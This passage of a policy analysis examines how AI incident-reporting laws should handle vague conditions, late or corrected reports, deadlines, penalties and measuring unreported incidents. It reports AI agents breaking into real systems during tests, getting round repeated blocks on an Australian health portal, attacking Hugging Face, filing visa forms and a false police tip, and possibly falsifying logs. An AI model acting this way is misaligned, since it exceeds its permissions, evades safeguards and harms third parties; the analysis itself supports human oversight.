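A vague condition makes relief worth less to the company it is meant to persuade. In the earlier worked example, with a one-in-five chance of discovery and a discounted fine of $200,000, reporting and silence each cost $300,000 on average. Suppose the discount now depends on good faith, and the company's lawyers put the chance that a court will accept its good faith at 70%. The expected fine rises to $290,000, because there is a 30% chance of paying the full $500,000. Reporting then costs $390,000 on average, which is $90,000 more than staying silent.

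The legislature could compensate with a bigger discount, but it would have to cut the fine to about $71,000 to make the two costs equal again. Companies certain to pass the test would then pay far too little. Clearer conditions would get companies to report without weakening deterrence as much.

Vague wording also makes compliance hard to check. Mission Local reports that in August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A developer that classes an event as below the threshold doesn't have to tell the state. Officials who receive no reports can't know whether there were no incidents, a developer made an honest mistake, or it never looked for any. They may find out only if something worse happens, and a court will then judge the decision with that outcome in mind.

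Vague wording therefore usually postpones a dispute until after the incident, when the stakes are higher and memories worse, rather than settling it. A vague standard can still be sensible if lawmakers don't know enough to write a good rule and someone has the power to fill in the details soon. The Transportation Department filled them in within months of the TREAD Act, while the health department took more than three years. Nobody did so in the bank cases, and the courts are still divided.

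The choice can also change over time. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want policymakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. In a pilot safe harbour of the kind GovAI recommends, the regulator could start with a general good-faith condition, publish each decision without naming the developer, and then write a rule based on those decisions.

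### Narrowing the standard

Presumptions can settle the easy cases in advance. A legislature could presume that an event is reportable if an agent altered its own logs or reached an outside network, and leave the developer to prove otherwise. It could also presume that a developer who reports acted in good faith, as many child abuse laws do for people who report. An enforcer would then need evidence of dishonesty to withdraw the relief.

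Examples can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity if the right office has power to issue them. An agency could explain that an AI agent's escape during a hacking test is not part of an evaluation designed to elicit deception, unless the test plan identified it as such before the test began. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act as needed. Illinois directs its emergency management agency to issue guidance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California gave its Office of Emergency Services much less power. Under SB 53, the office can write regulations that designate equivalent federal reporting standards, but it has no general authority to define what counts as discovering an incident.

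If an event doesn't resemble any published example, a developer could ask for an advisory opinion. US healthcare companies can already ask the health department's inspector general whether a planned business arrangement would break the law against kickbacks. The inspector general usually has 60 days to answer. The answer binds only the department and the company that asked, but the inspector general publishes it with the names removed so others can learn from it.

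An answer that takes 60 days comes too late for a developer with a 72-hour reporting deadline. An AI authority would have to reply within a day or pause the deadline while it considers the question. The law would also have to protect the question as if it were a report, because asking whether an escape is reportable reveals the escape.

Records made at the time are the best evidence of what a developer believed and whether the belief was reasonable. SB 53 requires developers that redact published documents to keep the full versions for five years, but it doesn't require them to record why they decided against reporting an incident. A short form would fill this gap by requiring the developer to write down what it knew, which logs it had and had not examined, which legal definitions it considered, and whether anyone disagreed. The developer that wrote the half-page memo in the example would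 have had to state that it had not examined the logs.

Records also matter in banking. After a Texas court upheld the broad reading of the bank safe harbour in 2004, FinCEN and the banking regulators advised institutions to have internal processes for handling their reports.

Developers may ask lawyers to write these records to keep them privileged. That makes the records less useful, because an American company that cites its lawyer's advice in its defence generally waives privilege over that advice. Having engineers write a factual record, with the legal advice in a separate document, avoids most of the problem.

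The law should also specify whose belief counts. In a large company, an engineer may suspect deception while the manager who signs the memo knows nothing about it. If the law required each developer to name an officer who decides whether events are reportable, a court could examine what that person knew. The officer would need a duty to seek out the engineers' views, or companies could protect themselves by keeping the officer ignorant. SB 53's anonymous internal channel could help, because large developers must generally share concerns raised there with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A company whose directors had received such a warning would struggle to claim that it honestly saw nothing to report.

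The government needs a named decision-maker too. In California, an official at the Office of Emergency Services might tell a developer that an event is below the threshold, but the Attorney General could disagree and sue. The developer could use the official's answer as evidence that its decision was reasonable, but SB 53 has no good-faith defence for failing to report. The legislature could avoid this by requiring the office to answer in writing and binding the Attorney General to that answer if the developer disclosed all the relevant facts it had.

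## Handling late, incomplete and corrected reports

A developer that correctly decides to report an incident will often still get some facts wrong, because the deadline comes before the investigation ends. If the law punishes every early mistake, companies will file as late as they can and reveal as little as possible. But forgiving every mistake would let a company leave out the worst fact and add it only after someone else has found it.

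### Why first reports are often wrong

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the systems were simulated.

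In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with clearer signs that the systems were real, and one model, Mythos 5, kept attacking until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly.

The number of incidents was wrong too. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. Anthropic says the first search and the first analysis were both weak partly because it wanted to disclose quickly.

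Companies in any industry can miscount incidents, but mistaking their cause is a problem more specific to AI, because the quickest evidence of why a model did something is the model's own explanation, which may be wrong. A first notice should therefore cover what happened and who needs to act, and leave the cause until later.

### Reporting in stages

Article 73(5) of the EU AI Act lets the provider of a high-risk system submit an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one, if necessary to report on time. Under Article 73(6), the provider must investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

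The EU's scheme for general-purpose models is more detailed. According to act legal, the initial report covers seven of the nine required items, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The other two, the root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, can come later. A provider that lacks some of the information must record that it is missing. It then sends an intermediate report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

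Act legal notes that the Commission's template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. The flaw is small, but an official who opens the file later may not be able to tell whether missing information is still to come or was left out.

California lets developers file an amended report when they learn more, but does not require them to. If Anthropic's incidents had been reportable there, the state's file could still contain the explanation the company has since withdrawn.

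The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has better rules for corrections. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must file whatever it knows by the deadline and give a reason for anything it cannot answer. It cannot edit a submitted report and must file each update as a complete new version, so NHTSA can see what changed. NHTSA also asks companies that find an error to contact it as soon as possible and mention the correction in an updated report.

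Requiring a reason for every gap in a report makes evasion easier to spot. In August, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, the company's reply did not address the question, so the members had to ask again.

A legislature can also let companies correct a report without penalty for a set period, which is 30 days under the TREAD Act. Thirty days from filing would be too short for many AI incidents. A period starting with Anthropic's July disclosure would have ended on 29 August, before the company published its new analysis. A fairer rule would count from the day the company learns of the error and cover only what it did not know when it filed. Without that second limit, a company could omit a damaging fact, wait to see whether the regulator found it,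 and add it on the last day.

### Deadlines for the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI worked out on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Counting from that day gives four different deadlines under the main American and European texts.

| Reporting clock | Source | Position in July 2026 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Not in force until 1 January 2027 | 23 July |
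| 5 days | EU Code of Practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | In force for signatories, but without fines until 2 August | 25 July |
| 7 days | Moran bill in Congress | Not passed | 27 July |
| 15 days | California SB 53 | In force, but state officials judged the attack below the threshold | 4 August |

Article 73 also sets a 15-day limit, but the article covers high-risk systems and probably doesn't bind anyone yet. So only the five-day deadline could have applied to OpenAI.

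Even that date is debatable, because 25 July was a Saturday. EU law generally moves a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day, here Monday 27 July, but it is unclear whether this applies to a voluntary code. NHTSA avoids this ambiguity by stating that weekends and holidays do not extend its five-day deadline.

If OpenAI had filed an initial EU report on 25 July, its first intermediate report would have been due on 22 August. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, so under the EU schedule officials would have received an update slightly before the public did.

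The starting point of the clock can change the result more than its length does.

| Clock starts when | 72 hours | 5 days | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack begins (11 July) | 14 July | 16 July | 18 July | 26 July |
| Hugging Face discloses it (16 July) | 19 July | 21 July | 23 July | 31 July |
| OpenAI identifies its agents (20 July) | 23 July | 25 July | 27 July | 4 August |

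If the clock had started with the attack, the three shorter deadlines would have expired before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A deadline that runs from the incident itself is easy to check and gives developers a strong reason to monitor their agents, but it penalises a company for failing to report something it did not know.

If the clock starts with the victim's disclosure, anyone can verify the start date. OpenAI would then have missed a 72-hour deadline by at least a day, but would have had one day left to meet a five-day deadline. However, some victims never notice an intrusion, and a developer may not realise that a published attack involved its own system.

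Starting the reporting period when the developer discovers the incident is fairest, but an authority has to rely on the developer's records for the date. New York and Illinois will start it when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which could be between 16 and 20 July in this case. If OpenAI's engineers first had enough facts on 18 July, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 21 July. The irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May might also have started a reporting period for an earlier incident.

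### The Medicare and visa-form disclosures

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got round repeated blocks on an Australian government website. It reached non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails and text messages the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

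OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the first access. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 55 of those days, but it knew for the other 29. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

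The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox for security tips, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw and shut the portal, and it first rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office heard about the breach after nine days. A reporting rule should name an address that officials monitor around the clock and require them to acknowledge each report, because a strict deadline for the company will achieve little if officials don't read the report promptly.

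OpenAI's voluntary framework for publishing such incidents, which appeared on 16 September, set the loosest timetable for cases like this one. According to an email among the released documents, the limit is six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

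Delaying publication is reasonable because attackers could use the flaw before the victim repairs it. The security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. But the risk of attack does not justify delaying a private warning to the victim, who needs it to make the repair.

The timing of Anthropic's visa forms is less clear. Aydogan reports that the company told the State Department on 8 October about 19 applications from August and one from May. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025, a year that other accounts do not give. If that is right, Anthropic disclosed them about 14 months after the model submitted them, rather than two. Anthropic identified most of its cases through a transcript review that began in July. It looked first for serious cyber incidents and only later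 for milder ones, but press accounts do not give the date it found the visa forms.

Hoefer sees at least three clocks in the related case of the false homicide tip. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October. Most of the delay came before discovery, whereas OpenAI's 29-day delay in the Medicare case came after it.

No company seems to have missed a legal reporting deadline in either the Medicare breach or the visa forms case. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and the White House demanded immediate reports only after Anthropic had come forward. But the dates in both cases can be used to test a safe harbour that rewards prompt reporting.

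| Condition for relief | Medicare breach | Visa forms | Homicide tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report within 72 hours of discovery | 26 days late | Met only if Anthropic found them on or after 5 October | 6 days late |
| Report within 15 days of discovery | 14 days late | Met only if found on or after 23 September | Met |
| Report within 21 days of discovery, as in the EPA's Audit Policy | 8 days late | Met only if found on or after 17 September | Met |
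| Report before the victim or authority finds out | Met | Apparently met | Met |

OpenAI would have received no relief under any of the fixed deadlines, but full relief under the last condition, despite waiting four weeks. Neither result is satisfactory. The email was valuable because Services Australia had not detected the breach, but the flaw stayed open while OpenAI waited. Under the illustrative clause set out earlier, OpenAI's late report would still have been inadmissible as evidence, but its penalty would not have been reduced.

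Relief may also have made little difference in either case. Australia sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and a safe harbour in California or Illinois could not stop an Australian prosecution. In the visa case, no agency has announced a penalty and the department processed none of the applications, so protection from fines would have given Anthropic little extra reason to hurry.

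The visa forms illustrate another weakness of a deadline that starts at discovery. A company decides when to search its transcripts and what to search for first, so searching less delays the start of its deadline.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA's standing order on automated-vehicle crashes has produced the closest thing AI incident reporting has to an enforcement record. The agency served the order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance.

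NHTSA's crash reporting order originally required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report after ten days. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) notes that companies had to report even if their information was incomplete or unverified. Under the order's third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, they have five days to file the first report and must update it in the middle of the next month if they have learned something materially new. NHTSA said it wanted to keep the safety benefits while reducing unnecessary burdens. The order is now due to last until April 2028.

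The best-known case concerns Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging when the company briefed regulators on 3 October.

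Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to accept two years of closer supervision, which the agency could extend to three. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and the Justice Department deferred prosecution for three years. California's utilities commission had also fined it $112,500.

These penalties total about $2.1 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, which hurt the company much more. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. An AI developer needs no such permit to train or release a model, so a regulator would have to rely more on fines.

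Cruise was penalised for leaving out something that many of its staff already knew, not for filing an early report with gaps, which the order allowed. A staged reporting rule can allow for what a company does not yet know and still punish this kind of omission, provided the company must keep a record of what it knew when it filed.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's late crash reports on 19 August 2025 (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). The agency had found numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

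In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for further information in its investigation into missed five-day reporting deadlines. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) listed the investigation as still open in late April 2026, and no finding or penalty appears to have followed by December 2026. An investigation that lasts more than a year is not much of a deterrent to late reporting, though NHTSA may yet impose a large fine.

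Tesla's explanation raises the question of whether a company knows what its computers have recorded. AI regulators will face the same question. NHTSA defines "notice" to include information from any internal source, including vehicle reports, whether or not the company has verified it. If a car sent crash data to Tesla's servers, Tesla arguably had notice even if no employee saw the data. Under the same definition, the reporting period for the Medicare breach might have started on 18 June, when OpenAI's systems logged what the agent did.

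That would be harsh on a developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts. A legislature could instead give developers 30 days to scan their logs for signs of unauthorised access, then treat them as knowing whatever a competent scan would have found. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have counted as aware on 18 July, and a 15-day deadline would have expired on 2 August. OpenAI would have been 39 days late, but it would not have broken the rule merely because an agent misbehaved without anyone noticing.

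### Late notices under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies since 2018 to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company that misses the deadline must explain why, and one that does not yet have all the information can supply it in phases. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

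In practice the fines for lateness have been much smaller. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. The company learned on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained customers' data, and notified the authority on 7 February. Ireland's authority fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020 for notifying it of a breach about two days late and documenting the breach badly. The part of Twitter responsible under the GDPR notified the authority within a day or so of hearing about the breach, but the authority held that it should have known several days earlier, when another part of the group assessed the problem.

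The fines in these cases were almost the same, although one delay was about ten times as long as the other. They are not strictly comparable, because different authorities set them for companies of different sizes. Even so, a company could not infer from them that each extra day of delay would increase the fine.

Ireland has also penalised an incomplete notice. In December 2024 it fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach of Facebook accounts. Of this, €8 million was for leaving out information that Meta could and should have included in the notice, €3 million was for inadequate records, and €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the design of its systems. Relief that covered only faults in the notice would have reduced the total by less than 5%.

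In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour limit to 96 hours and requiring notice only of breaches likely to put people at high risk. That proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, and no adopted text appears to have changed the limit by early December 2026. The Commission seems to no longer consider 72 hours necessary for most breaches, which is some reason to be careful about copying the figure into AI laws. But a longer deadline would do more harm after an attack by an AI agent if the victim's systems remained exposed in the meantime.

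### Penalties that rise with delay

California sets the same maximum penalty for filing a report a day late as for never filing it. The Attorney General can seek a smaller penalty for a late report, but a company that has just missed its deadline cannot count on that.

Suppose the company in the earlier worked example finds an incident and misses its deadline. If the rule withdraws the discount and charges the full $1 million for not reporting on time, a late report costs $1.6 million, made up of that penalty, the $500,000 fine for the underlying violation and $100,000 in private costs. Staying silent costs $1.5 million even if discovery is certain, so the company has no financial reason to report late.

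A rule could keep the 60% discount for a late report and add $5,000 for each day of delay. A report that is 29 days late would then cost the company $445,000, which is less than the expected cost of not reporting if the chance of discovery exceeds about 30%. Because the penalty grows every day, the company has a reason to file now. The full $1 million would still apply if the authority finds the incident first, or if the company destroys logs or files a report it knows to be false.

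The daily charge must be high enough that companies don't treat it as the price of a delay. A developer preparing to sell shares might willingly pay $300,000 to keep an incident quiet for two months. Linking the charge to revenue would help. Ending the discount after a fixed period would also help, but a company that missed the cut-off would again have little reason to report the incident.

Daily penalties can also be too high. Under NHTSA's order the maximum is $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report that is 90 days late could cost about $2.5 million. At the Moran bill's maximum of $2 million a day, a developer that found an old incident and reported it 29 days late could owe $58 million. It would probably want a written assurance from the Commerce Department before it admitted anything.

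## Checking whether the relief works and when to end it

The discounts and deadlines in the earlier examples rest on guesses, especially about how likely an authority is to discover an unreported incident. A legislature can test those guesses only by watching how companies respond. It has to decide what to measure before the relief begins, because it is hard to estimate afterwards how many incidents companies previously left unreported.

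### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | Incidents reported, divided by an estimate of all reportable incidents | The total is always an estimate |
| Delay | Median days from incident to discovery, and from discovery to report | Companies supply the date of discovery |
| Completeness | Share of required items in the first report; share of reports whose account of the cause later changed | A long report can still omit the worst fact |
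| Near misses received | Number per 1,000 test runs, or per other unit of activity | Companies may send trivial ones |
| Protection claimed and disputed | Cases in which a company relied on the safe harbour; cases in which someone contested it | Few disputes may mean clear wording, or that nobody uses the protection |
| Use by the authority | Share of reports that led to a warning, an inspection, a published lesson or a new rule | An authority can issue warnings that nobody needs |

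Delays before and after discovery need separate figures because relief affects them differently. In the Medicare breach, a promise of leniency could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI waited after discovery, but only better monitoring could have led to earlier discovery.

How the authority uses reports is the easiest measure to collect, though also the most embarrassing to publish. If officials read reports and do nothing, companies take the risk of reporting candidly without anyone benefiting, and a better safe harbour won't fix that.

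### Why a rising count proves little

Suppose companies file 40 reports in the year before relief and 60 in the year after. They may have become more candid, but they may also have run more agents and had more incidents, or started reporting defensively. If incidents doubled from 100 to 200, the capture rate fell from 40% to 30% even though reports rose by half.

Counts of AI incidents are already rising without any safe harbour. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. Some of this 55% increase may reflect journalists' growing interest in AI.

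A single contributor can also distort a count. After its earlier collapse, the US government's automated exchange of cyber threat indicators grew from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to 10.3 million in 2024, again with no change in the legal protection. One cybersecurity platform, which joined in March 2024, supplied 89% of the indicators in that year's public collection. These figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

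The almost tenfold increase from 2023 to 2024 could look like success, but the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. In a 2024 report covered by The Record, the inspector general attributed the decline partly to the lack of any strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. An authority overseeing AI incident reporting should publish how many companies reported as well as how many reports it received, because a handful of developers could supply nearly all of them.

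### Estimating the capture rate from two lists

An authority can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing the incidents that companies reported with a second list from another source, such as auditors or outside researchers. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and check how many in a second catch carry the mark.

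Suppose companies reported 40 incidents, researchers found 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Companies therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents that researchers found, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all incidents, companies reported 40% of the total, and the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Because the lists are so short, the true capture rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, which means a total of roughly 70 to 160 incidents.

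The method also assumes that the two lists are independent, so that an incident is no more likely to be on one list because it is on the other. That assumption often fails for AI, because an attack on another company's servers is easier for outsiders to find and harder for the developer to hide. The following incidents would produce exactly the same lists:

| | Visible to outsiders | Hidden in a developer's logs | All incidents |
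|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Reported by companies | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Found by researchers | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| On both lists | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The true capture rate here is 18%, less than half the estimate. Researchers never saw the hidden incidents, so their list can't show how often companies report them. The method can therefore be least accurate for these incidents, where relief is most useful.

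The authority could instead overestimate the number of missing reports if its second list were made up of employees' complaints to the Attorney General. Employees have little reason to complain about an incident that the company has already reported, so the second list would overlap very little with the first.

Companies may also report an incident only because an outsider has found it. In November 2026 CNA noted that AI companies had disclosed some of the year's breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them. If five of the 12 shared incidents were reported for this reason, the authority should remove them from the company list. The estimate then becomes 35 × 30 / 7 = 150 incidents, with a capture rate of 23%. The authority can make this correction only if it records who knew about each incident first.

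A random audit largely removes the problem. An auditor who doesn't know what a developer has reported could draw test runs at random, read the logs, and only then compare the findings with the developer's reports. Because incidents are rare, the auditor would need to sample more heavily from risky runs, such as those with internet access, and adjust the estimate to correct for this. The logs must also be complete, which they won't be if an agent has falsified them.

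### How few harmful events hospitals recorded

The inspector general of the US health department tested hospital reporting this way. Reviewers, including physicians, examined the medical records of a random sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and identified about 300 events in which care had harmed a patient. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained those events.

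The first of two studies from 2012 estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured 14% of the events, although every hospital in the sample had such a system. Administrators explained that staff had not regarded 62% of all events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

The second study checked whether hospitals had reported the same events to state authorities. About 60% of events nationally occurred in states with a reporting system, but only 12% of all events met a state's criteria for a report, and hospitals reported 1%. State systems captured about one in 12 of the events they required hospitals to report. Most of the missing events had never entered the hospital's own system, so the inspector general blamed hospitals more for failing to identify events than for concealing those they knew about.

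These studies don't show that legal protection fails. Congress created a federal privilege for patient safety reports in 2005, but the implementing rule took effect in January 2009, three months after the patients in the sample were discharged. However, most states already protected hospitals' internal reviews from litigation to some extent, so the low capture rate does show that partial protection was not enough.

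In a follow-up published in 2025, the inspector general found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm to patients discharged in October 2018. The federal privilege was in force by then, but hospitals had also adopted electronic records and new ways of searching them, so the improvement cannot be credited to the privilege alone.

For AI, the hospital studies suggest checking first whether incidents reach a developer's own incident log. If engineers never log them, the developer needs better training and monitoring. If engineers log them but the company doesn't report them, relief from penalties is more likely to help.

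### How many bank reports anyone uses

Banks have the opposite record. They filed about 62,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, when the current system began, and financial businesses filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The number grew partly because the Treasury extended the filing duty to money transmitters, casinos and securities firms.

The safe harbour for these reports dates from 1992 and was in place when the numbers were still small, so it cannot explain most of the increase. Congress widened the reporting duties after the attacks of September 2001, regulators imposed large fines for missed reports, and banks installed software that flags transactions automatically. The safe harbour probably made it easier for banks to respond by filing more, because customers could seldom sue them over an unnecessary report, but nobody can say how many reports banks would have filed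 without it.

Estimates of how much of this material is useful depend on whom researchers ask. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their reports in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The institute wants lighter reporting duties, and the figure excludes investigators who searched the government's database without contacting the bank.

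The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. It estimated that 72% had used reports under the bank secrecy laws in investigations between 2015 and 2018. That is the share of investigators who used reports, not the share of reports used, and it includes routine reports of large cash transactions. This result and the earlier one can both be true if most investigators use the database but most reports in it never help anyone.

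An AI authority can avoid this argument by recording what happened to each report from the start. With so few developers, an official could note in a minute whether a report contained anything new and whether anyone acted on it.

### What anyone can measure for AI now

Mandatory AI incident reporting has produced almost no public statistics. As far as the public record shows, neither the European Commission's AI Office nor California's Office of Emergency Services had published a count of incident reports by 4 December 2026. New York and Illinois will have no reports to count until January 2027.

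The closest exception is the vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, which publishes its reports of automated-vehicle crashes as downloadable files. NHTSA warns that the figures are not adjusted for how many vehicles each company operates or how far they travel. The June 2025 amendment to the order also ended the duty to report some minor crashes, so fewer reports after that date would not prove that the cars had become safer.

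From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and aggregated. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly summary of reports from developers' employees.

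Together these could supply the two lists that the capture-rate estimate needs, but only for officials, because outsiders can't match incidents between two anonymised summaries. The first summary may also contain no incidents, given how high the law's threshold is. A zero would be consistent with perfect safety, complete concealment or a narrow definition. A zero would be more informative if the office also stated how many developers had contacted it about events below the threshold, and how long they took.

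Voluntary testing has produced one count with a clear denominator. Schwab and colleagues note that, across ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If the institute repeated the same tests, it could compare the new count with this one. The roughly 30 accounts that AI companies published between July and October cannot be compared in this way, because nobody knows how many runs they came from.

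Other countries are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on published information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### The 2015 Act's expiry dates

Legislators can force themselves to look at such evidence by attaching a sunset, a date on which a provision lapses unless they renew it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 began with a ten-year term. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) lists the first three expiry dates, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates of the lapses.

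| Expiry date | What followed |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Lapse from 1 October to 12 November, during a government shutdown |
| 30 January 2026 | Lapse from 31 January to 3 February |
| 30 September 2026 | Congress extended the Act beforehand, in a stopgap funding bill |
| 11 December 2026 | No renewal on the public record by 4 December |

The sunset was meant to prompt a review but has not done so. According to Hunton, the February extension changed only the expiry date. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Act still does not specifically address AI.

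The official evaluation arrived too late to help. The Act requires inspectors general to assess it jointly every two years, but Commerce OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024, came out on 18 December 2025, after the Act had already expired once. The required assessment concentrates on procedures, privacy and barriers to sharing, and it doesn't have to estimate how much sharing the legal protection caused. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the Act had contributed positively to sharing, but it didn't estimate the size of the effect either.

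A sunset clause also gives leverage to anyone who can block renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal of the law include a provision on speech. Bureaucracy Times says the provision would bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with whether companies share threat data.

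The House's annual defence bill would renew the cyber sharing law through 2035 and include a definition of AI. But the Senate failed to open debate on its own version in July, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports.

Other programmes have come to depend on the temporary law. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes industry groups warning that a lapse would put Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities, fundamentally at risk. Short extensions also make planning harder. After the February renewal, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) observed that companies could not easily tell whether they could rely on the Act long term.

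### What the lapses did to sharing

Accounts of the first lapse conflict. The Record's *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) reported that about a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, which runs the exchange, said sharing was "holding steady". Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) also judged that the lapse had little practical effect. In October 2026 the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry sharing group, said he had not seen much change without a long-term extension.

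CyberScoop's opinion article *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025) claimed instead that the volume of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. Its author heads public policy at a cybersecurity company and relied on unspecified preliminary data. Andersen had an interest too, since his agency would look bad if its partners had stopped talking to it, though he also wanted Congress to renew the Act.

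The two claims may concern different kinds of sharing, since analysts who know each other can keep talking while automated feeds slow down or stop. Senator Gary Peters said that one company had gone from sharing information about attacks within 30 minutes to taking 24 hours, according to MeriTalk. One company's experience can't establish that many others slowed down too, but if they did, a monthly count of what they shared would have barely changed, and only a measure of delay would have revealed the damage.

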